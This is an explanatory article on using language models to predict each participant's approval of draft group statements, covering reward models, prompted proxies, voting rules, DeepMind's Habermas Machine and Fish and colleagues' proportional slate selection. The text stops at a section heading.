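# Using language models to predict whether each participant would approve a draft statement

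## What it means to predict a participant's approval

Groups often need a written text that most of their members can accept, such as the recommendation of a citizens' assembly or the joint position of a committee. A large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can draft such a text from the members' own written opinions. It can also produce more drafts than people can read. Asking 100 participants to rate 200 drafts each would require 20,000 ratings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had this problem even with groups of four or five people. In their later training rounds, the system wrote 48 drafts for each question, and the participants rated six.

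A proxy estimates how one participant would rate one candidate statement, without asking that participant. It takes as input the question under discussion, a profile (whatever the system knows about the participant) and the candidate statement. Its output, the predicted approval, may be a score, a rating on a scale or a yes or no.

Predicting approval is like filling in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each candidate statement. Real ratings fill a few of the cells and the proxy fills the rest, including whole columns for statements written after the participants last answered anything. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for building voting procedures out of calls to language models. It writes the cell for participant *i* and statement *α* as *u<sub>i</sub>(α)* and calls a request for a model to supply that number a "discriminative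 query".

The meaning of a predicted approval score depends on the question the real participants answered. Bakker and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a statement, while Fish and colleagues asked how well it captured their viewpoint. Someone can agree with a compromise that captures their view only moderately well, so a model that accurately predicts answers to one question may not accurately predict answers to the other.

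### Two kinds of proxy

A reward model is a language model trained further to give scores instead of writing text. Bakker and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and added a final layer that outputs a single number. For training data, they paired the statements each participant had rated, so six ratings yielded 15 pairs, and dropped pairs with tied ratings. They then trained the model to predict which statement in each pair the participant had rated higher, given the question and that participant's written opinion.

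Scores from this kind of training have no natural unit. Adding ten points to every score for one participant would not change the order within any of that participant's pairs, so the pairs alone do little to show whether a 3 means as much approval for one person as for another. Bakker and colleagues assumed, "for simplicity", that scores are comparable between people.

The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose model without training it on ratings. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their prompt lists a participant's free-text survey answers, then the same participant's ratings of four other statements with the reasons for each, and then the new statement with its rating left blank. The model assigns a probability to each of the seven possible ratings, and the proxy returns the probability-weighted average, such as 4.3. Using the average instead of the most likely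 rating keeps ties rare when the procedure ranks participants by their approval.

The reward model was first trained on ratings from 1,524 people, whereas a prompted model needs only the participants' profiles and can start on a new topic the same day.

Profiles vary widely in how much information they contain about a participant. If a profile lists only age, sex and party, two people who match on all three get the same predictions. A paragraph of written opinion gives the person's view on the question. Past votes or ratings show how the person uses the scale, which a paragraph of opinion does not. An interview can supply reasons and priorities that are relevant to statements nobody has thought of yet.

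### From individual approvals to a group choice

Once the table is full, an aggregation rule uses it to choose a statement. Suppose five participants rate two statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and suppose for now that every rating is correct.

| Participant | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| **Mean** | **5.0** | **4.6** |
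| **Minimum** | **2** | **4** |

Choosing by the highest mean gives A, while choosing by the highest minimum, which depends only on the least satisfied participant, gives B. Economists call the first rule utilitarian and the second Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by the condition of the worst-off.

Between the two lies a continuous family of rules with a parameter for aversion to inequality, which is zero for the mean and infinite for the minimum. In the example a mild aversion is not enough to change the result: the geometric mean, at parameter 1, still puts A ahead by 4.64 to 4.57. At parameter 2, which gives the harmonic mean, B leads by 4.55 to 4.17. So the same correct ratings support either statement, and the choice of rule is a decision about how much one person's objection should weigh. (In the one experiment where Bakker and colleagues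 compared such rules on real groups, they found no reliable difference in the ratings people gave.)

A ranked vote uses only each participant's ordering of the statements. Four of the five prefer A, so A wins. The fifth participant's two-point gap counts no more than anyone else's one-point gap. This loses information, but it avoids the assumption that one person's 4 equals another's. With more than two statements, there are many ways to count the rankings. The Borda count gives *m* − 1 points to the top statement in each participant's ranking of *m* statements, *m* − 2 to the next and so on down to zero, and the statement with the highest total wins. Other methods, including one by Markus Schulze, start from the majority winner of each head-to-head comparison.

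### How to measure a proxy

Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. Fish and colleagues measured an error of 0.93 on their seven-point scale across 500 test predictions, made by hiding each of five statements in turn for each of 100 participants.

When choosing among statements, predicting the order of ratings matters more than predicting their level. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of ratings that the proxy puts in the right order. Ties count as half, so a proxy that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Fish and colleagues reached 86.7%. But a proxy could order some pairs correctly just by telling popular statements from unpopular ones, or generous raters from strict ones, without predicting how a particular participant responds to a particular statement. Accuracy changed little when the test was restricted to pairs that shared a statement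 (83.3%), which removes the first advantage, or to pairs that shared a participant (87.4%), which removes the second. This is decent evidence that the proxy had picked up something about individuals, though on one topic (abortion) and with detailed profiles.

A simple baseline shows how well one could predict approval without a language model. Two natural choices are to predict the majority answer for each statement or each person's usual answer. If 85% of participants approve a statement, predicting "yes" for everybody is right 85% of the time. An accuracy of 87% would be poor for that statement but excellent for one that splits the group in half.

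People's inconsistency in their own ratings limits how accurate any proxy can be. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, which gives a measure of self-consistency, and removed the least consistent raters from the training data. The limit on accuracy can be higher than the self-consistency rate. Someone who would approve a statement nine times in ten, independently each time, gives matching answers 82% of the time, but a proxy that always predicts approval for that person is right 90% of the time. Low self-consistency still means a low limit, so raw accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the participants are.

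### Averages and individuals

A proxy can predict a group's mean rating exactly and still be wrong about most of the people in it. Suppose a proxy predicts a 5 from every participant for statement A above. The predicted mean of 5.0 is correct, but four of the five predictions are wrong, and the worst one predicts that the only participant who objects would support the statement.

Errors cancel in an average when they point in different directions. If a proxy typically misses by one point, and its misses are independent and do not lean either way, the predicted mean for 1,000 people will typically be off by only about 0.03 points. That may be accurate enough for an opinion poll. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) evaluates individual and population predictions separately, using six language models trained on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals.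 The models captured individual preferences that party lines alone would miss. Adding their predictions to a random sample of real answers also gave better estimates for the population than the sample alone. This second finding would not establish that the models could predict what any particular volunteer wanted.

Averaging out errors doesn't help with a rule that depends on the lowest approval in the group, because one wrong prediction can determine the result. Errors in the same direction also don't cancel. If a model overestimates everyone's approval by half a point, it will overestimate the group's mean by half a point, however large the group.

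### The precursor: virtual democracy

Researchers were predicting people's votes before the current language models existed. In the late 2010s, they trained a model of each stakeholder's preferences on example choices, then applied a voting rule to the models' predictions whenever a new decision came up. They called this approach "virtual democracy".

The largest attempt concerned autonomous vehicles. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a car with failed brakes should hit. They learned a model of each visitor's preferences, but a car cannot run a million models in a split second, so they merged them into one summary model and used that to make the decision. The summary model no longer shows who would have objected. Feffer,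 Heidari and Lipton, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, later examined whether this averaging is fair. The individual models were also weak. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which reused the data, reports only 13 comparisons per respondent, describes this as too few for accurate personal models, and fits one model per country instead.

Kidney exchange is a looser case. Patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the largest possible set of transplants. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 online workers to choose between fictional patients who differed in age, drinking habits and history of skin cancer. They pooled the answers to calculate a weight for each of eight patient types, which the algorithm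 used only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. As Noothigattu and colleagues pointed out, the method did not use models of individual participants to vote on their behalf. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept that would need to involve doctors, policy-makers and patients before any real use.

The food-rescue project came closest to today's systems. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops to charities. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each built a model of how donations should be distributed, either by answering comparisons or by setting weights directly, and then picked the version that best matched their beliefs. The models ranked the possible recipients of each donation, and a Borda count combined the rankings into a recommendation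 for the staff. Inspecting and choosing their own proxies took participants several individual sessions each, and 15 of the 23 people who began completed them all.

Prediction errors matter more under some voting rules than others. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) had about 100 comparisons from each food-rescue voter and predicted roughly 90% of comparisons correctly. They proved that under the Borda count, random errors are very unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores differ by a sufficient margin. They also proved that a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities, including Schulze's method, lacks this protection.

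To see why, suppose 55 of 100 voters rank option X first and Y second, while the other 45 rank Y first and X last of several. X beats Y by 55 to 45. If the model swaps neighbouring options for one voter in five, about 11 of the 55 flip to Y, but hardly any of the 45 flip to X, because X is far down their lists. Y then wins by about 56 to 44. The Borda count puts Y ahead both before and after the errors, because it already takes account of how low the 45 rank X. The proof assumes that errors scatter at random around each person's true ranking, independently from person to person, so it doesn't cover a model that misreads one kind of voter in the same direction every time.

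All three projects worked with options described by a short list of features, such as driving distance or a patient's age. A candidate statement has no such list, and changing one clause can change whether a reader approves of it. Language models made it possible to predict responses to free text, and researchers' goals have become more ambitious as a result. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis on "digital twins" of citizens, takes up Hidalgo's 2018 proposal for software agents that would let people take part in political decisions more often and in finer detail than elections allow.

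There are three main views on how far predicted approvals may replace real ones. The first is that predictions may be used to shortlist statements, provided that people decide among those that remain. The second, more permissive view is that predictions may replace votes in a process with mathematical guarantees, if tests show that the predictions are close enough to what people would have said. The third view, contrary to both, is that predictions should not stand in for people, because approval is something a person has to give.

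## The view that predictions may shortlist statements while people decide

Two systems from Google DeepMind let proxies shortlist the drafts and leave the final choice to people. Bakker and colleagues built the earlier one in 2022, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published its successor, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. Both use versions of Chinchilla, so they don't show what current language models can do, but they are still useful as detailed examples of how to divide the job between predictions and people.

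### How the 2022 system chose a statement

Each session put four or five people from the UK into an online group and gave them questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" For each question:

1. Each participant wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words, with a limit of five minutes.
2. A drafting model with 70 billion parameters read the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. The software shuffled the order of the opinions for each draft to get more variety.
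3. The reward model read the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, and gave a score. It did this for every participant and every candidate, so a group of five needed 80 scores.
4. A welfare function (the aggregation rule) combined the participants' scores for each candidate into a single number. The candidate with the highest number went to the participants.
5. The participants rated it from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), alongside statements produced in other ways.

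The participants waited between 20 seconds and two minutes for the drafting and scoring to finish.

Bakker and colleagues trained the drafting model on earlier statements that participants had rated as well written, and deliberately ignored whether participants agreed with them. If they had kept only the statements people agreed with, the model might have learned to write one kind of safe compromise, leaving few distinct drafts for the model that predicts approval to rank.

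The reward model learned from pairs of agreement ratings, including ratings of statements the system wrote without using the participant's opinion. The researchers dropped every pair whose ratings were one point apart or less because this made training faster and the model more accurate. The first round of data collection gave 6,639 pairs and the second gave 3,795, for a total of 10,434.

The training loss was cross-entropy on which statement in the pair the participant had preferred. In its standard form, this takes the gap between the model's two scores, *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>, and converts it into a probability that the participant prefers statement 1:

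*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. If the model scores statement 1 two points higher, *P* is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the participant preferred statement 1 and 2.13 if they preferred the other. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, so confident mistakes count most.

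### The welfare function

Write *u<sub>i</sub>* for participant *i*'s predicted approval of a statement, *n* for the number of participants and *a* for aversion to inequality. The welfare of the group is

*W* = [ (*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>1−*a*</sup> + … + *u<sub>n</sub>*<sup>1−*a*</sup>) / *n* ]<sup>1/(1−*a*)</sup>

This formula covers the family of rules described earlier, from the mean at *a* = 0 to the minimum as *a* grows without limit. At *a* = 1 it would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. With *a* = 10, each score is raised to the power −9, so a score of 2 contributes 1/512 to the sum and a score of 4 only 1/262,144. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the least satisfied participant's score.

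Training doesn't determine the overall level of each participant's scores, which matters more for some values of *a* than for others. Suppose the model's scores for one participant in a group of five are ten points too high on every candidate. If candidates are ranked by their mean score, each gains two points and the winner stays the same. If they are ranked by their minimum score, that participant may never have the lowest score, in which case their objections don't affect which candidate wins. Bakker and colleagues used the mean for their main results.

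### What selection by the proxy added

To isolate the proxy's contribution, Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with the same drafting model without selection. That model wrote one draft and showed it to the participants, whereas the full system wrote 16 and showed the one with the highest predicted mean. They also tested the original Chinchilla without fine-tuning, with and without three worked examples in its prompt.

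Participants first rated the question rephrased as a proposal ("We should lower the speed limit on roads"). On about half the questions, at least one person disagreed with the rest. The table gives the results for those divisive questions.

| How the statement was produced | Statements less divisive than the original proposal | Rounds with unanimous support for a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, best of 16 by predicted approval | 65.6% | 40.8% |
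| Fine-tuned model, one draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Original model with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Original model without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Unanimous support means that everyone at least "somewhat" agreed. Fine-tuning the drafting model alone did not increase unanimity, which rose only with selection.

The evidence for that improvement is moderately strong. The 95% confidence intervals for 40.8% (35.4 to 46.2) and 31.9% (26.8 to 36.9) overlap slightly. That doesn't rule out a real difference, and a regression on the individual agreement ratings also favoured the selected statements (*p* = 0.011). The regression result was stronger on topics that neither model had seen in training (*p* = 0.0002).

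Selection can raise approval, as it did in one published round on whether to ban smoking in the home. The single unselected draft proposed a ban where children are present, and the four participants answered "neutral", "agree", "disagree" and "neutral". The selected draft supported a ban in public places but not in the home, and the same people answered "somewhat agree", "strongly agree", "somewhat disagree" and "strongly agree". The mean rose from 4 to 5.5 on the seven-point scale. The participant who wanted smoking banned everywhere disagreed with both drafts.

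Selected statements might do better simply because they are better written. Participants did rate the full system's statements as "excellent quality" more often. Bakker and colleagues therefore had the system write some statements for groups of five using only three or four of the members' opinions. All five participants rated these statements without knowing whose opinions it had used.

People whose opinions the system had left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their ratings of the writing's quality differed by only 0.10 points, with an interval that includes zero. So the statements were tailored to the people whose opinions went in. But the test can't show how much of the tailoring came from the proxy, because the drafting model had not seen the missing opinions either.

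### From scores to predicted rankings

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) reports that the Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of deliberative democracy, and that its designers tested it with 5,734 participants in the UK. The machine still pairs a drafting model with a reward model, but replaces the welfare function with a simulated election.

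The drafting model writes a batch of candidates, for instance 32. A "personalised reward model" scores each one for each participant, using that participant's written opinion. The software keeps only the order of the scores, which gives a predicted ranking for each participant. A ranked voting method then picks a winner from these rankings. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, one reason for the change is that the welfare function depends on the doubtful assumption that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared directly. Rankings avoid both that assumption and the problem of overall levels.

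Participants ranked four statements at a time. The reward model learned from the six pairs in each ranking, in much the same way as its predecessor, according to *Habermas Machine*, a summary on the forum LessWrong of the *Science* paper and its supplement. *Habermas Machine* also reports that the reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, against 70 billion for the drafting model. The reward model still predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that the team prompted without training it for the task.

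### Where people vote and where only predictions do

The machine holds elections at two levels, which are easy to confuse. Some have real voters and some have only predicted ones.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participants | Write their opinions |
| 2 | Models | Write candidate statements and choose which to show, using predicted rankings |
| 3 | Participants | Rank the statements they are shown; the count gives an initial winner |
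| 4 | Participants | Write critiques of the initial winner |
| 5 | Models | Write revised statements from the opinions, the initial winner and the critiques, and choose which to show, again using predicted rankings |
| 6 | Participants | Rank the revised statements; the count gives a revised winner |
| 7 | Participants | Choose between the initial and the revised winner |

The sequence takes about 15 minutes per question. Predictions alone determine which drafts reach the participants, once before the critiques and once after. The rest of each round depends on the participants' real rankings, which are never counted together with predicted ones.

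The critique round gives people a way to influence the text itself. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that revised statements won more approval than initial ones, even after allowing for the extra time and effort people had put in. (They also gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would.)

*Habermas Machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the participants compared statements from the full machine with statements from stripped-down versions. In the first round they preferred the full machine's statement, which said the government should encourage turnout without coercion, a compromise that none of them had suggested. After the critiques, they preferred a statement from a version without the simulated election. A single session can't show which version is better in general, but in this one real votes overrode the machine's choice,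 as they should under this view.

### Counting the rankings

All the elections, real and simulated, use the method devised by Markus Schulze. Suppose five participants rank four statements as follows.

| Participant | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |
| 4 | C | D | A | B |
| 5 | D | A | B | C |

In pairwise comparisons, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each by 4 votes to 1. A also beats C, and B beats D, each by 3 to 2. But D beats A by 3 to 2, so every statement loses to at least one other and there is no outright majority winner.

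Schulze's method resolves this by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is the smallest number of winning votes at any of its links. The chain from A to B to C to D has four votes at every link, so its strength is 4. D's only victory is over A, with three votes, so the chain from D to A has strength 3. A therefore finishes above D despite losing to it head to head. A also finishes above B and C and wins, because its chains to them have strength 4, while their chains to A must pass through D and have strength 3.

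If these are predicted rankings and the proxy wrongly puts B above A for participants 1 and 2, B beats A by 3 to 2. B also beats the other two statements, so swapping two pairs of neighbouring statements has changed the winner. This is a small example of a weakness that Kahng and colleagues proved: methods based on head-to-head majorities lack the Borda count's protection against random prediction errors.

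*Habermas Machine* uses Schulze's method because it is fairly robust to strategic voting and because near-copies of a statement can't change the outcome. Near-copies are a serious problem when a language model writes the statements people vote on, since many of its drafts will be variations on the same compromise.

The Borda count handles near-duplicate statements badly. Suppose three of five people prefer A to B. With two statements on the ballot, A wins by 3 points to 2. Now suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A gets two points from each of its three supporters, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three and two points from each of the others, for a total of 7. B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Under Schulze's method, A still wins because it beats both versions of B by 3 to 2.

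So there is a trade-off between protection against duplicate drafts and protection against prediction errors. Schulze's method makes sense for the real votes, which have no prediction errors. The simulated elections have both duplicate drafts and prediction errors, and it isn't obvious which does more damage.

Its resistance to strategy also helps less in the simulated elections. Participants there submit a written opinion instead of a ranking, so anyone who wanted to sway the prediction would exaggerate that opinion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* acknowledges that the machine's design relies on sincere opinions and calls for research on how to detect or discourage insincere ones.

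### Did the simulated election help?

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that when researchers removed parts of the machine one at a time, the simulated election contributed most to statements that groups endorsed highly. This agrees with the 2022 comparison, where selection from 16 drafts produced the gain in unanimity. These results are fairly good evidence that selection by proxies is worth doing, at least in groups of about five people discussing British policy questions.

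The better-known result, that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, is weaker evidence about proxies because it compares the whole system with people who wrote a single statement by hand. The margin was also slight, according to *Habermas Machine*. The mediators were untrained members of the same participant pool, and professionals might have done better.

### The case for shortlisting

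The main argument for this view is that a wrong prediction does little harm if people can still reject the result. If a proxy overestimates the appeal of a draft, the participants lose about a minute reading it and ranking it low.

Another published example from Bakker and colleagues shows the kind of error that people can catch. The selected statement on whether the government should subsidise house prices began with "We believe" and then repeated one participant's opinion almost word for word, including a remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle". Another participant had opposed subsidies altogether. Someone reading only the statement could mistake it for the group's position, but the group's members would see that it wasn't.

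Human choice can also make up for a mediocre proxy. Suppose there are 16 drafts, the group's true approval of them follows a bell curve, and the proxy's scores correlate at 0.5 with true approval (0 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect). Suppose also that people pick the draft with the highest true approval from those they are shown. The table shows how many standard deviations above the average draft the chosen statement would be.

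| Who chooses | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| The proxy picks one of 16 | 0.9 |
| People choose from four random drafts | 1.0 |
| People choose from the proxy's top four | 1.5 |
| People choose from all 16 | 1.8 |

People get most of the benefit of reading all the drafts by reading a quarter of them. If the proxy were useless, the third figure would fall to 1.0, the same as for four random drafts. The proxy would be worse than no proxy only if its scores were negatively correlated with true approval. The calculation is idealised because it treats the group's approval as one number and the proxy's errors as random, but it explains why the case for shortlisting doesn't require an especially accurate proxy.

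The approach also scales well, because the computer does the extra scoring when there are more drafts or participants. A participant who ranks four statements does the same amount of work whether the models have written 16 drafts or 16,000, and whether the group has five members or 5,000.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes the machine's outputs as proposals, "subject to critique, refinement, and ultimately, approval or rejection by the human participants", and says the machine is not meant to produce binding policies on its own. Bakker and colleagues warned that someone could present a generated consensus as unanimous when it misrepresented a minority, or use it to justify actions that the group had not endorsed.

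However, the argument depends on people having a real chance to say no, which the Habermas Machine's procedure only partly provides. A ranking of four statements always has a winner, even if the participants dislike all four. In the last step, participants choose between two winners, but they aren't asked whether they would accept either as the group's statement. Critiques let people object, but they lead to another set of statements to rank. For the safeguard to work fully, a real process would need a ratification vote with the option of adopting nothing. This would be easy to add and would require only one more vote from each participant.

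### The drafts that nobody sees

The most serious objection to shortlisting is that people can vote only on the drafts the proxy selects. Participants can reject a draft whose approval the proxy overestimated, but they can't rescue one that was left off the shortlist because the proxy underestimated its approval.

A shortlist can leave out a draft that all five members of a group would happily accept. If the proxy wrongly predicts that the fifth member would strongly oppose the draft, it loses the simulated election. The group then chooses the best of the remaining drafts and may be fairly satisfied with it. Nobody complains about the missing draft because nobody knows it existed. If the proxy makes this mistake about the same kind of person every time, those people will keep choosing from lists that suit other people better, and the voting records will look normal.

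The existing experiments offer some reassurance that filtering does more good than harm. In the 2022 comparison, people on average liked the drafts the proxy selected more than unselected drafts, which were in effect random draws from the same pool. But the comparison didn't test the selected drafts against the best of the discarded ones, so it can't show how often the proxy discarded a draft that the group would have preferred, or who would have preferred it.

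*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* raises a version of the objection about the drafting model, that voters could have an equal say in the choice and still feel that none of the candidate statements represents them. The Habermas Machine had no mechanism to make its drafts diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates. The essay recommends that the set of drafts reflect majority and minority opinions in proportion, with some drafts leaning towards one perspective and some towards another, and that researchers develop ways to measure whether it does.

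That would help, but it only answers half of the objection. However diverse the 32 drafts are, the proxy's predictions still determine which few the participants see, so a minority's preferred draft could be in the pool every time and never make the shortlist.

The essay also proposes that participants could see the rankings the model predicts for them and correct mistakes, and that the system could ask a clarifying question whenever it was unsure about someone. But checking a predicted ranking of 32 drafts means reading all 32, which is the work the predictions were supposed to save. Participants could instead check a sample, and clarifying questions would take little of their time.

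Palomo Hernández takes the complaint further, arguing that participants in the DeepMind experiments had no control over the agenda either. A language model wrote the questions from a set of examples, and the researchers removed questions they considered likely to provoke extreme views. The participants worked alone and in private, and they only gave opinions and evaluated statements. Palomo Hernández concludes that the design gives people a secondary role.

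Part of this criticism applies more to the experiments than to shortlisting itself. An organisation could let its members set the questions, discuss them face to face and add their own statements to the ballot, and still use a proxy to shortlist the machine-written drafts. Letting members add statements would also weaken the objection about unseen drafts, since anyone who felt the shortlist had left them out could write an alternative. In the published procedure, participants could only critique the winning statement and hope that the next drafts would reflect their critiques.

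### What has followed

Some later work tries to give the proxy a better profile of each person. *Deliberative Machines*, a University of Waterloo thesis, introduces a system that uses a language model to lead each user through a reflective conversation about how they want an AI system to behave, then builds a reward model for that user. These models were more accurate than ones built without the reflection and needed fewer examples, especially when users' values differed widely. A proxy that predicts people's preferences more accurately should discard fewer of the drafts they would have liked.

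*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* mentions early evidence from other researchers that a tool similar in spirit to the Habermas Machine can improve Community Notes, the fact-checking comments that users write on the social network X.

The essay also proposes a way to reach larger groups. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground among the tables in clusters of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The proposal would still need a decision about who votes above the first level. People still decide if all thousand residents rank the final candidates, but if each table's statement is used in place of its ten members' votes from then on, the process is again assuming that those members approve of the final text.

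## The view that predictions may stand in for votes inside a process with guarantees

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion policy and used their answers to produce five statements to represent them. The participants never saw those statements. A language model predicted how each participant would rate the drafts, and the predicted ratings determined which drafts were kept and which participants each one would represent. After the selection was final, a second sample of 100 people rated the five statements.

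The case for letting predictions stand in for votes has two parts. Fish and colleagues first prove that a process built on a model's answers to certain queries represents people fairly if those answers are perfect. They then test how closely a real model's answers match that assumption.

This division has two advantages. The proof doesn't depend on any particular model, so a better one can replace GPT-4o without anyone redoing the mathematics. The proof also covers every statement that somebody could write, whereas people can only vote on statements that exist and that they have time to read. But the proof can't show that the model's answers are right, so the guarantee depends on how well those answers have been tested.

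DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept, whereas Fish and colleagues select a slate of *k* statements that may contradict each other. Each statement should express a complete viewpoint and represent an equal share of the participants.

### How the proxy rates a new statement

The median participant took 26 minutes to complete the survey. Participants answered four background questions in their own words, including where their beliefs came from and which situations they found borderline, and summarised their position in three sentences. They then rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating. GPT-4o had written the examples without seeing anyone's answers.

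GPT-4o then sees all ten answers and predicts the eleventh, the participant's rating of the new statement. The instructions describe the model as a text-completion system that helps a user fill in a survey, and ask for the user's most likely next answer. (In the accuracy tests, one of the five examples took the place of the new statement, so the prompt contained only four rated examples.)

The proxy returns the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, calculated here for two invented participants.

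| | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Rating 6 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | **4.3** |
| Participant B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | **3.6** |

For participant A, the expected rating is 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.05 = 4.3. The most likely rating is 4 for both people, but A's expected rating is higher, which matters when deciding whom a statement represents.

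The average discards some information. If the model predicts that a third participant is equally likely to answer 1 or 6, the expected rating is 3.5, almost the same as B's. But B is probably lukewarm, while the third participant either loves or hates the statement, and a real vote would show which.

### Balanced justified representation

Fish and colleagues use a standard of fairness called "balanced justified representation". With *n* participants and *k* statements, each statement should represent *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. For 100 people and five statements, that is 20 people each.

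The standard concerns groups large enough to deserve their own statement. Such a group has a valid complaint if all its members would rate the same statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level.

In symbols, write *ω*(*i*) for the statement assigned to participant *i*. A slate satisfies the standard if there is a balanced assignment *ω* for which no group *S*, statement *α* and threshold *θ* meet all three of these conditions:

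- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *u<sub>i</sub>*(*α*) ≥ *θ* for every *i* in *S*
- *u<sub>i</sub>*(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for every *i* in *S*

Balance prevents a small group from taking up too much of the slate. Suppose three people choose three statements. Two people like only A and A′, and the third likes only B and B′. The slate A, B, B′ contains something for everyone, so it satisfies an older standard called justified representation. But two of its three statements represent only one person. Under a balanced assignment, one of the two people in the majority is assigned B or B′ and has a valid complaint, because they like neither.

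The standard promises less than one might assume. A view shared by 19 people out of 100 has no claim to any of the five statements. In the abortion survey, roughly eight participants preferred the example that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it afterwards, and no statement on the final slate clearly spoke for them. (Three of the five statements were strongly pro-choice, one was pro-life and one took a position in between.)

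The guarantee also protects groups rather than each of their members. If a complaint needs at least 20 people, and one person in a group of 20 gets a statement at the required level, the other 19 are too few to complain, however badly their own statements suit them. A stricter rule would drop the required level and count a complaint whenever everyone in a large enough group prefers the same other statement to their own. Fish and colleagues show that for some sets of preferences, no slate can satisfy that rule.

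### The greedy process

The process that meets the standard builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Find the statement whose *n*/*k*-th highest rating, among the participants who remain, is as high as possible.
2. Assign it to the *n*/*k* remaining participants who rate it highest, and remove them.
3. Repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

Suppose two statements must represent six participants, with each statement representing three people. The possible statements about cars in a town centre are X (ban them), Y (ban them at weekends) and Z (allow them and make buses cheaper). The true ratings are as follows.

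| Participant | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the first round, the third-highest rating is 5 for X, 3 for Y and 4 for Z. The process picks X, assigns it to participants 1, 2 and 3, and removes them. Among the other three, the lowest rating is 0 for X, 2 for Y and 4 for Z, so Z completes the slate. Everyone gets a statement they rate at 4 or higher.

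Now suppose the proxy mispredicts two ratings of X. It predicts 3.9 for participant 3, whose true rating is 5, and 4.1 for participant 4, whose true rating is 3. X still wins the first round, since its third-highest predicted rating is 4.1. But the process counts participant 4 as represented by X, and participant 3 stays for the second round with participants 5 and 6. Among those three, the lowest rating is 2 for Y and 1 for Z, so Y joins the slate instead of Z.

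Participants 4, 5 and 6 would all have rated Z at 4 or higher, and none of them rates X or Y above 3. They are half of the participants and have a valid complaint under any assignment. Two prediction errors of 1.1 points were enough to cause this, and the average error in Fish and colleagues' tests was not much smaller, at 0.93.

Predicted ratings therefore determine which statement wins each round and then who counts as represented by it. The second decision also affects later statements, because a participant removed from the process no longer influences them.

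In practice, predictions also matter before any statement is drafted. GPT-4o was poor at working out which participants could agree with each other, so Fish and colleagues used software to group them. The software samples 50 points from summaries of the participants' answers, has the model rate how well each point fits each person, and groups people with similar ratings. The model then drafts a statement for each group, aiming to satisfy the group's least satisfied member, and the discriminative query scores the drafts.

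### Why the process works with perfect answers

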